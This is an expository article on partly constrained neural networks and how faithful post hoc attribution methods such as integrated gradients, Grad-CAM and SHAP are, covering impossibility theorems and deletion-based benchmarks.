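# Constraining part of a neural network so that post hoc explanations of the rest are more faithful

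## What is a partly constrained network, and what is explained after training?

A neural network is a function made of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them and usually applies a non-linear step, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit labelled examples. This procedure doesn't make the weights easy for a person to interpret, and a typical network has millions of them.

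Some researchers explain a network after it has been trained, which is called post hoc explanation. These explanations are usually attributions, which are scores for how much each input feature contributed to an output. Other researchers restrict the form of the network before training so that people can read its workings directly. A partly constrained network combines the two approaches. Its designers restrict certain layers or operations (the constrained part), let the rest learn without that restriction (the free part), and use attribution methods to explain the free part after training. They hope the restriction makes those explanations more faithful, meaning closer to what the network computes.

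### A small classifier

Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, trains a small network to tell photographs of cats from photographs of automobiles, using 300 images of each. Its convolutional layers slide small filters across the image and record how strongly each filter responds at each position, producing a grid of numbers, called a feature map, for each filter. A pooling step then reduces each of the last 16 feature maps to a single number. The final layer multiplies each of these 16 features by a weight and adds the results to get the logit, which is the network's score for a class before another function turns it into a probability. The network classifies 86.5% of test images correctly.

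The layers that turn the image into features are called the backbone, and the final layer is called the head. A network with a thousand classes has a thousand logits, and a language model has one for every token (word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary.

In this example the head is already easy to read. Anyone can list the 16 products and see which features pushed the logit towards "automobile". The list doesn't show why a given feature was large for this photograph, because the backbone computed that value. Attribution methods try to explain this by tracing the logit back to the pixels.

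### The main attribution methods

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the derivative of the logit with respect to each pixel. It measures how fast the logit changes as that pixel changes very slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, compute it for a whole image with one backward pass. Input times gradient multiplies the derivative by the pixel's value. In a linear model without a constant term, these products add up exactly to the output. In a deep network, the derivative describes the logit's behaviour only for images very close to the given one.

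A one-variable example from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, exposes the weakness. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both methods give x no credit, although x alone moved the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients, the remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, starts from a baseline x′, a value that represents the absence of the feature (for images, often black). It follows a straight line from the baseline to the input x and averages the gradient along the way:

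$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

With baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient in the example is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average gradient of one half by the distance of 2 gives x the full credit of 1. In general, the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Computing them takes between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations per image.

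Grad-CAM works on feature maps instead of pixels. For each map in the last convolutional layer, it averages the gradient of the logit over the map and uses that average as the map's weight. It then adds up the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and stretches the resulting coarse heatmap to the size of the image.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the logit and divides it among the units of the layer below by one of several fixed rules, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that a common rule gives the same result as input times gradient, up to a scale factor.

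SHAP is based on an idea from the economics of cost sharing. It switches the features one at a time from their baseline to their actual values, records how much each switch changes the output, and averages these changes over all possible orders. Since n features have n! orders, practical versions can only approximate the average.

Occlusion and RISE need no access to the inside of the network. Occlusion slides a mask across the image and records how far the class probability drops at each position. RISE covers the image with many random masks and scores each pixel by the average output over the masked images in which that pixel stayed visible.

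These methods can disagree even when each does what its definition requires. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients attributes the whole change in output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight line from baseline to input. The averaging behind SHAP attributes half of the change to each variable, because the output changes only when the second variable is switched from its baseline value to its input value, whichever order is used. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one answer "somewhat subjective".

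### Faithful, plausible and well localised

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that earlier work often treated as one. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. Localisation, a further property specific to images, is the degree to which an attribution falls on the region people consider relevant, for example inside a box drawn around the object.

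Birchfield's classifier shows that a faithful explanation can score badly on localisation. For a second version, Birchfield added a five-pixel-wide white square to the top-left corner of every automobile photograph in the training set. The resulting network was right on 98.0% of test images with the square and only 63.0% without it, so it clearly relied on the square. On marked images, the gradient map peaked inside the square 96% of the time. Such a map is highly faithful, but it scores badly on localisation because the car is elsewhere in the image. Natural photographs raise the same problem in a milder form. Sundararajan and colleagues found that the leaf under a butterfly contributed to the classification, but a localisation test using a box around the butterfly would count that attribution as an error.

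The opposite failure is more dangerous, since nobody has a reason to question a heatmap that looks right. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) took a standard image classifier and fixed at zero the weights connecting the lower part of the last feature maps to the next layer, so the bottom 24% of the image could not affect the output. The network still learned to classify, with 66.5% accuracy against 71.5% for the same design without the zeros. They then showed it images of two animals of the same species, one above the other, with the lower one mostly or wholly in that bottom region. Grad-CAM highlighted parts of the region too, and a viewer who saw both animals highlighted would find the explanation reasonable. On average, the heatmap's vector norm in the region was about 22% of its norm over the whole image.

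The averaging step causes this because it gives each feature map a single weight, which Grad-CAM applies everywhere, including places that the later layers ignore. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, had already identified this flaw and proposed multiplying the gradient and feature map position by position instead. In the test by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, their method, HiResCAM, avoided false highlights by leaving the dead zone blank, but it also omitted evidence. It left the rest of the lower 61% of the image blank, although much of that area influences the output because units high in the feature map respond to pixels further down.

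The masked classifier is a small partly constrained network. Because of its fixed zeros, certain pixels cannot affect the output, whatever the free convolutional layers learn. Researchers can therefore check a heatmap against a known correct answer about which pixels cannot matter, which they can't do with an ordinary network.

Without one, researchers have to look for other signs that an explanation is unfaithful. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the explanations changed. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained network. The result depends partly on how researchers set up the check. Guided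 backpropagation passes a later, reformulated version, according to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023).

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be part of a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Tests therefore have to intervene on the model or its input, for instance by deleting the highest-scoring features and measuring the effect. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect every method to fail in some cases, and they call for faithfulness to be graded by degree instead of judged as a yes or no.

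It is not always obvious what an explanation should be faithful to. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) put two heads on one unchanged backbone. The heads differed by a fixed vector added to the weights of every class, which shifts all the logits for an image by the same amount and leaves the predicted probabilities identical. Layer-wise relevance propagation still produced very different heatmaps for the same class, with localisation scores of 65.7% and 11.9%. Each heatmap could be accurate about its own head, because the method explains a logit and the two heads' logits differ. The result counts against the method if we assume that models with the same predictions reason in the same way. Many tests make this assumption, according to Jacovi and Goldberg.

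### Where a constraint can sit

Designers have placed constraints at several points in a network, and the location determines what is left for post hoc methods to explain. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives the useful criterion that the readable component has to be part of the computation, so that changing it changes the output. A readable display that the network doesn't use to produce its output would not qualify.

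A designer can constrain the head, which is the network's last layer, to a few non-zero weights per class or to some other form that people can check by hand, and leave the whole backbone free. In the cat-and-automobile network, such a constraint might leave four features in use instead of 16, but it would not show what those four respond to.

Some designs constrain **the arithmetic of every layer** by replacing the basic operation throughout the network. The main example is the B-cos layer, whose response shrinks unless its input points in nearly the same direction as its weights. This fixes the form of every layer, but training still determines the weights and therefore the features, which have no names attached.

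A unit's **receptive field** is the region of the input that can affect it. In most deep image networks, it grows from layer to layer until it covers most of the image. A designer can stop this growth, as in BagNet-33, where each feature depends on a patch 33 pixels wide. The design does not constrain how the network turns a patch into evidence for a class. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) groups BagNet-33 with B-cos networks as models built to give good attributions.

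A concept bottleneck is a middle layer that forces the prediction to pass through variables people have named, such as "has whiskers" or "has wheels". The layers that compute those variables from the image remain unconstrained, as does any information the variables carry beyond what their names describe. Some designs add a side channel around the bottleneck to recover lost accuracy, so part of the prediction bypasses the concepts.

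Constraints on attention and weights are most common in language models. Attention lets a model combine information from different positions in a text, using a weight for each position. Gao and colleagues describe the Backpack language model, in which each word has a fixed set of vectors for its different senses, and the output is a sum of these vectors with non-negative weights. People can read the sum, but the network that chooses the weights for a given context is unconstrained. Other designers force most of a model's weights to zero during training. This leaves few enough connections to trace by hand, but training still determines which connections remain and what they do.

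### Two camps, and proposals between them

Researchers disagree about whether post hoc explanations are worthwhile. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that for serious decisions, people should use only models whose form makes them understandable. "Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, making the original unnecessary. An approximation may also use different features from the model. For example, a rule based on race could imitate a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, because race is correlated with both, but it would misrepresent how the model makes its predictions.

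This argument applies best to explanations that are simplified copies of a model. It applies less well to gradients, which are exact properties of the network. Rudin's separate objection to heatmaps is that they leave too much out. In one example, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on the same photograph of a dog. Both may correctly show which pixels matter, but they don't show how the network gets from those pixels to a husky rather than a flute.

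Those who explain models after training reply mainly that their methods apply broadly. Sundararajan and colleagues stress that integrated gradients requires no change to the network, and Wang and colleagues make the same case for gradient methods in general. This matters because most organisations take a ready-made model and think about explanations later. Many who favour these methods also expect constraints to reduce accuracy. Rudin calls it a myth that they must, though the evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful variables, and Rudin concedes that interpretability is much harder even to define for images.

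In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) criticise both post hoc methods and models built to be explained. They describe a cycle in post hoc research in which researchers propose a method, others show that it is unfaithful, and a new proposal follows. Because the methods carry no guarantee of faithfulness, nobody could recognise a faithful one if it appeared. Models built to be explained are usually only partly constrained, but people read the explanation as if it covered the whole model. Older language models with attention are the standard example. Attention takes a weighted sum of internal representations, and the weights show how much each one counted. But an unconstrained recurrent network produced those representations and may have mixed several words into each one, so a large weight at a word's position need not mean that the word was important.

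Jacovi and Goldberg had argued earlier that a claim of inherent interpretability needs the same tests as any post hoc explanation.

Madsen and colleagues describe three approaches between the camps. The first trains the predictive model together with an explanation method, so that the method's explanations become faithful to that model. A known problem is that a learned explainer can select features that encode the prediction instead of features that support it. The second trains the model on inputs with parts missing. Inputs with deleted features then resemble the training data, so researchers can measure faithfulness directly and search for the explanation that scores best. Researchers have done this with the language models RoBERTa and GPT-2. The third has the model state its own reasons in words, as chatbots do. Madsen and colleagues saw little evidence that these statements matched the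 model's computation, and they knew of no way to make them match.

All three leave the architecture alone and change the training. Partly constrained networks also fall between the camps, but they alter the architecture and rely on post hoc methods to explain the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues list this combination as an open direction for research on language models. They expect structural constraints to make post hoc analysis more faithful, but report no measurements of this effect.

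## Why should constraining one part help to explain another?

An attribution is a short list of numbers, while a network could compute an enormous range of functions. How much people can learn from the list depends on what they already know about the function. If they know it is a straight line, f(x) = wx + b, its value and gradient at one point determine it everywhere. But if they know only that it stays very close to some straight line, they can't use the gradient at one point to predict the function at other points, because tiny wiggles can give it any slope there while barely changing its values. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, prove both statements as the simplest case of a broader claim, that explanations of single predictions are useful only if the function is already simple.

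In theory, constraints help because restricting a network's form rules out many functions in advance, so fewer functions are consistent with the same scores. But the free part of a partly constrained network may still allow almost any function.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that scores from attribution methods that are both complete and linear reveal little when the range of possible functions is large.

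The scores of a complete method add up, as those of integrated gradients do, to the change in output from the baseline, which here may be an average over many inputs:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\, f(X)$$

Here Φ_j is the score of feature j, and μ is the distribution that supplies the baselines. For integrated gradients, μ is usually a single input, and for SHAP it is usually the training data.

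"Linear" describes the method here, not the model. Suppose the model is a sum of one-variable functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_p(x_p). A linear method then gives feature j the score it would give if f_j were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

The theorem also requires the class of possible models to be rich enough. The class is rich enough if, for any pattern the output might follow as one feature moves within an interval around its current value, the class contains functions that follow that pattern inside the interval and consist of a few straight pieces outside it. Networks with ReLU units compute functions made of straight pieces, so even moderately large ones qualify. The baseline must also fall outside the interval at least some of the time.

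Now suppose a user wants to distinguish two patterns, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". The user sees only the attribution and may apply any rule to it, including a random one. Specificity is the probability that the rule correctly accepts the first pattern, in the worst case over all models that follow it. Sensitivity is the corresponding worst-case probability of detecting the second. For every rule, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

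$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin already reaches this limit, since it gives 0.5 for both. A rule that reliably accepts the first pattern 90% of the time can't reliably detect the second more than 10% of the time.

A one-variable example shows why. Let f(x) = x. Let g rise in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, then fall in a straight line through 1 at x = 1 and continue downwards. A network with just two ReLU units can compute g for positive inputs, as 4·ReLU(x) − 6·ReLU(x − 0.5). With baseline 0 and input 1, both functions have an integrated-gradients score of 1. The gradient of f is 1 along the whole path, and the gradient of g is 4 on the first half and −2 on the second, which averages to 1. But if x increases to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 and g falls to 0.8. Any other complete method would also give f and g the same score with this baseline, because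 with one variable the score must equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0.

Two functions can also behave identically around the input but get different scores. The straight line 3 − 2x coincides with g from x = 0.5 onwards, but it equals 3 at x = 0, so its score is 1 − 3 = −2.

The proof generalizes this trick. For each feature of interest, it fixes the pattern that the output should follow near the input and extends it outside that interval with a straight line whose slope is left open. The model is the sum of these one-variable functions. Because the method is linear, the score of feature j depends only on its own function f_j. Completeness then makes that score equal to f_j(x_j) minus the average of f_j over the baseline. The pattern near the input fixes f_j(x_j), but the average changes with the slope, so choosing the slope can produce any score. Two models, one for each pattern,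 can therefore have the same score, which gives the user's rule identical evidence in two opposite cases.

### How bad is it in practice?

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it shows that a user can't rule out being misled, not that scores usually mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages. For the simple family f(x) = axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time.

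They then trained small networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, ten per dataset. For a sample of test inputs, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. Integrated gradients and SHAP predicted this change about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets but were also close to chance on images. The image experiments treated each pixel as a separate feature. People rarely read a heatmap one pixel at a time, so these results are weaker evidence about whole regions.

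The theorem does not apply to linear models, because most attribution methods recover them exactly. It also does not apply to the plain gradient, whose values need not sum to any particular total. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient correctly detects whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. How small the change must be depends on the function, and if the function bends sharply, the result may hold only for changes too small to matter in practice.

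### Which restrictions make scores informative?

Günther and colleagues ask what a user must know about a function for an explanation to tell them more than the prediction does. They compare the functions in the known class that give the observed prediction with the subset that also gives the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if, on some random samples of data points, it rules out combinations of predictions that were possible given the observed prediction alone.

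| What the user knows about the function | Method | Informative? |
|---|---|---|
| It is a straight line or plane | Gradient | Yes |
| It is within a small distance of a straight line or plane | Gradient | No |
| Its gradient has a maximum size | Gradient | No |
| Its gradient has a maximum size and a maximum rate of change | Gradient | Yes |
| It is a decision tree of any depth | SHAP | No |
| It is a sum of one-variable trees of any depth | SHAP | No |
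| It is a decision tree of limited depth | SHAP | Yes |

The rows on gradient size matter for network design. Limiting how fast a function's slope can change keeps the gradient at an input approximately correct nearby, so the explanation rules out some behaviour there. Limiting only how steep the function can be doesn't achieve this, because the slope can still change abruptly just beside the input. The negative results in the table hold even when the user receives explanations for any finite number of inputs, so more explanations don't make up for a missing restriction.

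A limit on steepness doesn't make integrated gradients or SHAP reliable either, since Bilodeau and colleagues can build their counterexamples from functions that satisfy such a limit. It does help a user who tests the model directly instead of relying on attribution scores. If the output can't change faster than a known rate, a finite number of trials will probably find any sizeable response. In their example, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect with over 90% probability whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark.

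The positive results of Günther and colleagues use a weak standard. An explanation counts as informative if it rules out anything, even if only in a tiny region, and the user may still be unable to answer the question that prompted it. They call informativeness necessary but by no means sufficient, and their proofs cover only tabular data. They note that image networks trained to resist small disturbances often have more readable gradients, which fits the theory, but they leave the connection for later work.

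### Agreement and validity

The theorems concern what scores reveal about a whole class of models, but a designer needs conditions to check on one model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) propose two such conditions in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a report that the company Guide Labs published that August. Both refer to a stated set of interventions, such as masking a word or changing an internal variable.

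Agreement means that the scores predict what an intervention will do. If the scores imply that a logit will change by Δ̂ and the measured change is Δ, the two must differ by no more than a stated tolerance ξ:

$$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \xi$$

An altered input or internal state is valid if training prepared the model for it. Otherwise, the measured change may reflect how the model handles unfamiliar inputs or states rather than the role of the feature.

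Users typically want to know what happens if a word or an object disappears, and plain gradients can get this wrong. A gradient measures the effect of a very small change to the input, which predicts the effect of removing the word or object only if the function is close to a straight line over the whole distance.

Explanations based on probes can be unfaithful for a different reason. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal values to see whether some property, such as the tense of a verb, can be recovered from them. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but the network may never use it, in which case changing the property inside the network doesn't change the output. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs cite earlier experiments in which probes recovered information with high accuracy even from randomised representations.

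SHAP can violate validity because it runs the network on mixtures of actual and baseline values, and an ordinary network may never have been trained on such mixtures. Occlusion has the same problem with masked inputs.

Training the network on inputs with parts missing can restore validity, but it doesn't guarantee agreement. In the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂) with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), SHAP gives each variable a score of one half. Setting either variable to zero lowers the output by 1, twice its score, and no amount of training on inputs with zeros changes this.

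Faithfulness in this sense is always relative to an intervention. In the one-variable example, the score of 1 for both f and g correctly predicts the effect of replacing x with 0, which lowers either output by exactly 1. It fails only as a prediction of what a small increase in x will do. Much of the apparent conflict between designers' proofs of exactness and the impossibility theorem arises because they concern different interventions.

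### Single features and groups of features

The min example fails because the two variables act together, and separate scores cannot represent that. In *Sum-of-Parts*, You, Qu and colleagues (2025) study how large the resulting error must be. They consider networks whose output is by design a weighted sum of terms, each computed from a subset of the features. To measure deletion error, they remove a set of features, compare the drop in a target function with the drop the scores imply, and add up the gaps over all possible sets.

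Take the product x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). Removing x₁, x₂ or both lowers the output by 1. With scores a₁ and a₂, the total error is

$$|1-a_1| + |1-a_2| + |1-a_1-a_2|$$

No choice of scores brings the total error below 1. It is exactly 1 if one variable gets all the credit, and also if the credit is split equally.

You et al. prove lower bounds of this kind for a product of any number of features. When the target is a sum of two overlapping products, they prove similar bounds for insertion error, which measures the effect of adding features to a blank input. They computed the bounds for 2 to 20 features. The totals grow roughly exponentially over that range, but growth beyond it is a conjecture.

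Each added feature doubles the number of possible deletions but multiplies the total deletion error by only about 1.94 on the fitted curve. The average error per deletion therefore falls slowly, to about 0.18 with 20 features, for a function whose output is 1. For insertion, the fitted total error at 20 features is about 200, spread over more than a million sets. The theorems prove that exact single-feature scores are impossible for such functions, but not that the typical error grows with the number of features.

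Scoring groups of features removes the error in these cases. If the target is a polynomial, the designer can put features that are multiplied together in the same group. You et al. prove that a polynomial with m such groups needs at most m scores to reach zero insertion and deletion error. For x₁x₂, one group containing both variables gets a score of 1, which correctly predicts the effect of every deletion.

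Scoring groups of features gives less detail than scoring each feature separately. For a product of all the features, the group with zero error is the entire input, and its score just repeats the output. The theorem also shows only that suitable groups exist, and training may not find them.

The network that You and colleagues build on this result is partly constrained. A trained module selects groups of image patches, an existing backbone scores each group separately, and another module weights the scores before adding them. Anyone can read the final sum, but why the backbone gave a group its score remains unexplained. The selection and the weights also depend on the whole image, so removing a patch may change which groups the network uses, and the original scores need not predict the outcome. The selection could also undermine the explanation if the shapes of the groups alone revealed the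 class. You and colleagues tested for this by training a second network to predict the class from those shapes, and its accuracy was 0.10%, which is chance level.

### How far does the benefit reach?

A constrained head can compute a logit as a weighted sum of backbone features, w₁h₁(x) + … + w_kh_k(x). As a function of the features h, the logit is linear and the theorem doesn't apply. Setting a feature to zero lowers the logit by exactly the product of that feature and its weight.

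The same logit can be almost any function of the pixels. If the first weight is 1 and the rest are 0, the logit is h₁(x), and an unconstrained backbone can make h₁ as complicated as the original network. Constraining the head therefore rules out none of the functions of the pixels that the proof relies on, so integrated gradients and SHAP remain as unreliable in the worst case as before.

An additive structure that reaches all the way to the input helps more, but still has limits. If a model is a sum of one-variable functions, SHAP recovers each variable's contribution exactly, measured against its average. This score gives the effect of replacing the feature with its baseline, but not how the output would respond to any other value. The table above therefore lists SHAP as uninformative for such sums when their components are unrestricted. Bilodeau and colleagues also build their counterexamples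 as sums of this kind, so an additive form alone doesn't exempt a model from the theorem.

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs make a similar trade-off with concept layers, one of which they use in their language model Steerling-8B. The logit is a sum of contributions from named concepts plus a residual, so the effect of editing a concept's contribution can be predicted exactly. But the sum stays exact even if the residual accounts for nearly all of the prediction, so they add training penalties to keep the residual small. They describe the result as a guarantee for specified questions, not an account of every neuron.

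Constraints on smoothness have a related problem. By the chain rule, a network's gradient is a product of its layers' derivatives, so restricting how sharply most layers can bend doesn't restrict the whole network if one layer on the path can bend without limit. Constraining every layer could in principle meet Günther and colleagues' requirement, but this would have to be proved for the particular design.

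Some constraints do help with the pixels directly, because they remove functions that the proof relies on. In the masked classifier of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, fixed zeros prevent part of the image from affecting the output. No permitted model responds to those pixels, so the class isn't rich enough for the theorem to apply to them. But nobody needs an attribution to learn that these pixels don't matter. Günther and colleagues similarly find that reporting the gradient is uninformative at the other extreme of their theory, where every function in the class has the same gradient. To help explanation, a constraint has to exclude many functions but still leave the user something to find out.

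Even exact scores for a linear model can mislead someone who wants to learn about the data. Suppose a measurement x₁ equals the target plus noise, and x₂ records only that noise. The best model is x₁ − x₂, which cancels the noise, so x₂ gets a non-zero weight although it has no statistical association with the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects proofs that gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, integrated gradients and SHAP all attribute importance to such variables. These attributions are faithful because the model does use x₂, but they are not evidence that x₂ is related to the target.

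The argument so far shows that a free part can remain rich enough for the theorem to apply. A trained free part may still not behave like the counterexamples, because training selects one function from the class, and that function may be fairly smooth. Experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that ordinary training isn't enough to make integrated gradients or SHAP reliable, but they used standard networks with no readable part. These proofs can't settle whether a particular constraint also changes what the free layers learn and makes their explanations more accurate, so that has to be tested empirically.

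## How is faithfulness measured, and can scores be compared across architectures?

Most tests of faithfulness delete features and compare the effect on the output with the attribution scores. They differ in how much they delete, what they replace it with, and whether training prepared the network for the altered inputs. These choices can determine which of two networks looks easier to explain.

### Deletion and insertion curves

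Incremental deletion begins with a complete image. The tester replaces pixels with a baseline such as zero, starting with the highest attributions, and after each step records the probability that the network gives to its original prediction c. The score is the area under the resulting curve, where f is the fraction of pixels deleted so far:

$$\text{Deletion} = \int_0^1 P(c \mid x \text{ without its top fraction } f)\, df$$

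If the attribution ranks the important pixels highest, deleting pixels in that order makes the probability fall early, so a smaller area under the deletion curve is better. Insertion starts from an empty image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area. For text, a common variant removes a fixed number of top-ranked words and records the drop in probability (comprehensiveness), or keeps only those words and records the drop (sufficiency).

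The area under a deletion curve is hard to interpret on its own, because most networks lose confidence once enough of the image is gone. It needs to be compared with a control, usually the same network with pixels deleted in random order. A ranking that beats the control carries some information about what this network responds to when pixels are replaced with this baseline.

*Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows, with examples and a theoretical argument, that the ranking of attribution methods by deletion and insertion is highly sensitive to the choice of baseline. A black patch used as the baseline can resemble a dark object, while a blurred patch may keep enough of the original image to leave the prediction unchanged.

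Faithfulness results also depend on when testers compute the attribution. They usually compute it once, for the intact image, and keep using it even after deleting most of the image. Hesse and colleagues found in their 2024 benchmark that under this procedure integrated gradients did better with the absolute values of its scores, as earlier studies had reported. When they recomputed the attribution after every deletion, the signed scores did better.

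Some methods, such as occlusion, are almost deletion tests themselves. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) makes this point about value zeroing, which sets features to zero and records the effect. In theory, no other method could beat it on a deletion test that tracks probabilities. Checking whether attributions add up to the change in output is even less informative for methods with completeness, because they pass by definition, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes.

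### Retraining after deletion

A deletion curve can fall merely because training didn't prepare the network for the altered images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They tested ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels cut the network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained from scratch on images with 90% of the pixels missing reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification had survived the deletion, but the original network couldn't use it.

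Hooker and colleagues' remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), computes an attribution for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trains and tests a new network on the modified images. If the deleted pixels carried the important information, the new network should do badly. They repeated this for deletion levels from 10% to 90%, with five networks at each level. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients identified important pixels no better than random selection. Two methods that compute heatmaps from many noisy copies of the image did far better. One averages the squared scores, and the other takes the variance of the scores.

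They also tried the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label. They ranked the features in exactly the wrong order. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, so a useless ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

A drawback of retraining is that the new network isn't the one whose explanation is being tested. Suppose two features carry the same information and the original network uses only one. A faithful attribution will rank that one first, but after it is deleted, the new network can learn from the other and reach the same accuracy. ROAR therefore tests whether an attribution finds information about the label in the dataset, which is related to faithfulness but can differ from it.

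Deleting pixels can add information. If an attribution reliably outlines the bird in an image, deleting those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and the retrained network can learn to classify the image by the hole's shape. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports another bias, toward blurry attributions, which persistently get better scores.

### Tests in which part of the answer is known

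The grid pointing game avoids deletion altogether. The tester picks images that the network classifies with high confidence, arranges four from different classes in a two-by-two grid, and computes an attribution for one of the classes. The score is the share of positive attribution A⁺ that falls in the cell x_i containing that class:

$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\sum_{p \in x_j} A^+(p)}$$

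A perfect map scores 1, and one spread evenly over the grid scores 0.25. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) shows why this score, which measures localisation, can't establish faithfulness. In one of the paper's grids, two cells contain dogs of different breeds. The network classifies each photograph correctly on its own, but in the grid, features of the second dog also affect the logit for the first dog's breed. An attribution that marks both dogs is therefore correct, but it scores lower than one that marks only the first. Rao and colleagues use only images classified with at least 99% confidence, which makes such cases rarer but doesn't rule them out.

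Rao and colleagues' stricter test, DiFull, passes each cell through the backbone separately and gives each its own classification head. A cell's logit then can't depend on pixels in other cells, so any attribution to those pixels is an error, much as in the masked classifier of Taimeskhanov and colleagues. Rao and colleagues also put the same class in two opposite corners, which exposes methods that highlight everything resembling the class. In one example, Grad-CAM highlighted a butterfly in a disconnected cell. A method that passes DiFull may still rank the pixels within the correct cell badly, and DiFull tests a rewired network rather than the one people use.

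Rao and colleagues found another source of unfair comparisons. Grad-CAM normally explains only the layers after the last feature maps, whereas gradient methods trace the logit back to the pixels, which is much harder. When the team applied all methods at the same layer, the differences between some of them essentially vanished.

The parameter randomisation check, which Adebayo and colleagues applied to guided backpropagation, can rule out a method but can't show that it is faithful. A heatmap that changes when the weights are randomised depends on them in some way, but so would meaningless noise computed from the weights.

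Synthetic images allow cleaner deletions. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) contains 50,500 rendered images of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The software can render the same bird without its beak, leaving no grey hole, and the network has already seen birds with missing parts in training. To score an attribution, *FunnyBirds* sums its values within each part, ranks the five parts by these sums, and compares that ranking with one based on how much the logit drops when each part is removed. It then averages the rank correlations and rescales the result so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0.5 means no relationship.

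In this test from the later benchmark by Hesse and colleagues, integrated gradients was the best general-purpose method on a ResNet-50. It scored 0.587, which corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.17. The ranking of the methods also changed between backbones, so a test on a single network can't show which method is best.

Hesse and colleagues know which parts identify each species in FunnyBirds, but they still have to infer what a network uses by removing parts one at a time. They acknowledge that this method treats the parts as if they acted independently, which need not be true of the network. They also recommend using the dataset alongside tests on natural photographs, since rendered images lack many of the difficulties of real ones.

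### Why deletion curves mislead across architectures

Comparing two explanations of one network is easier than comparing explanations of two networks. Unfamiliar inputs, such as images with a grey patch, affect both explanations of one network through that same network, but two networks can react differently to the same patch.

Deletion tests partly measure how unfamiliar a network is with deletions, and the size of this effect varies with the architecture. In their 2024 benchmark, Hesse and colleagues divided each ImageNet photograph into 16 patches and deleted the patch whose removal hurt the classification most. A standard ResNet-50 classified 41.9% of these images correctly. After further training on images with missing patches, it classified 54.0% correctly, a gain of 12 percentage points. The same training raised the accuracy of a vision transformer by 6.6 points and that of a B-cos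 ResNet-50 by 4.1.

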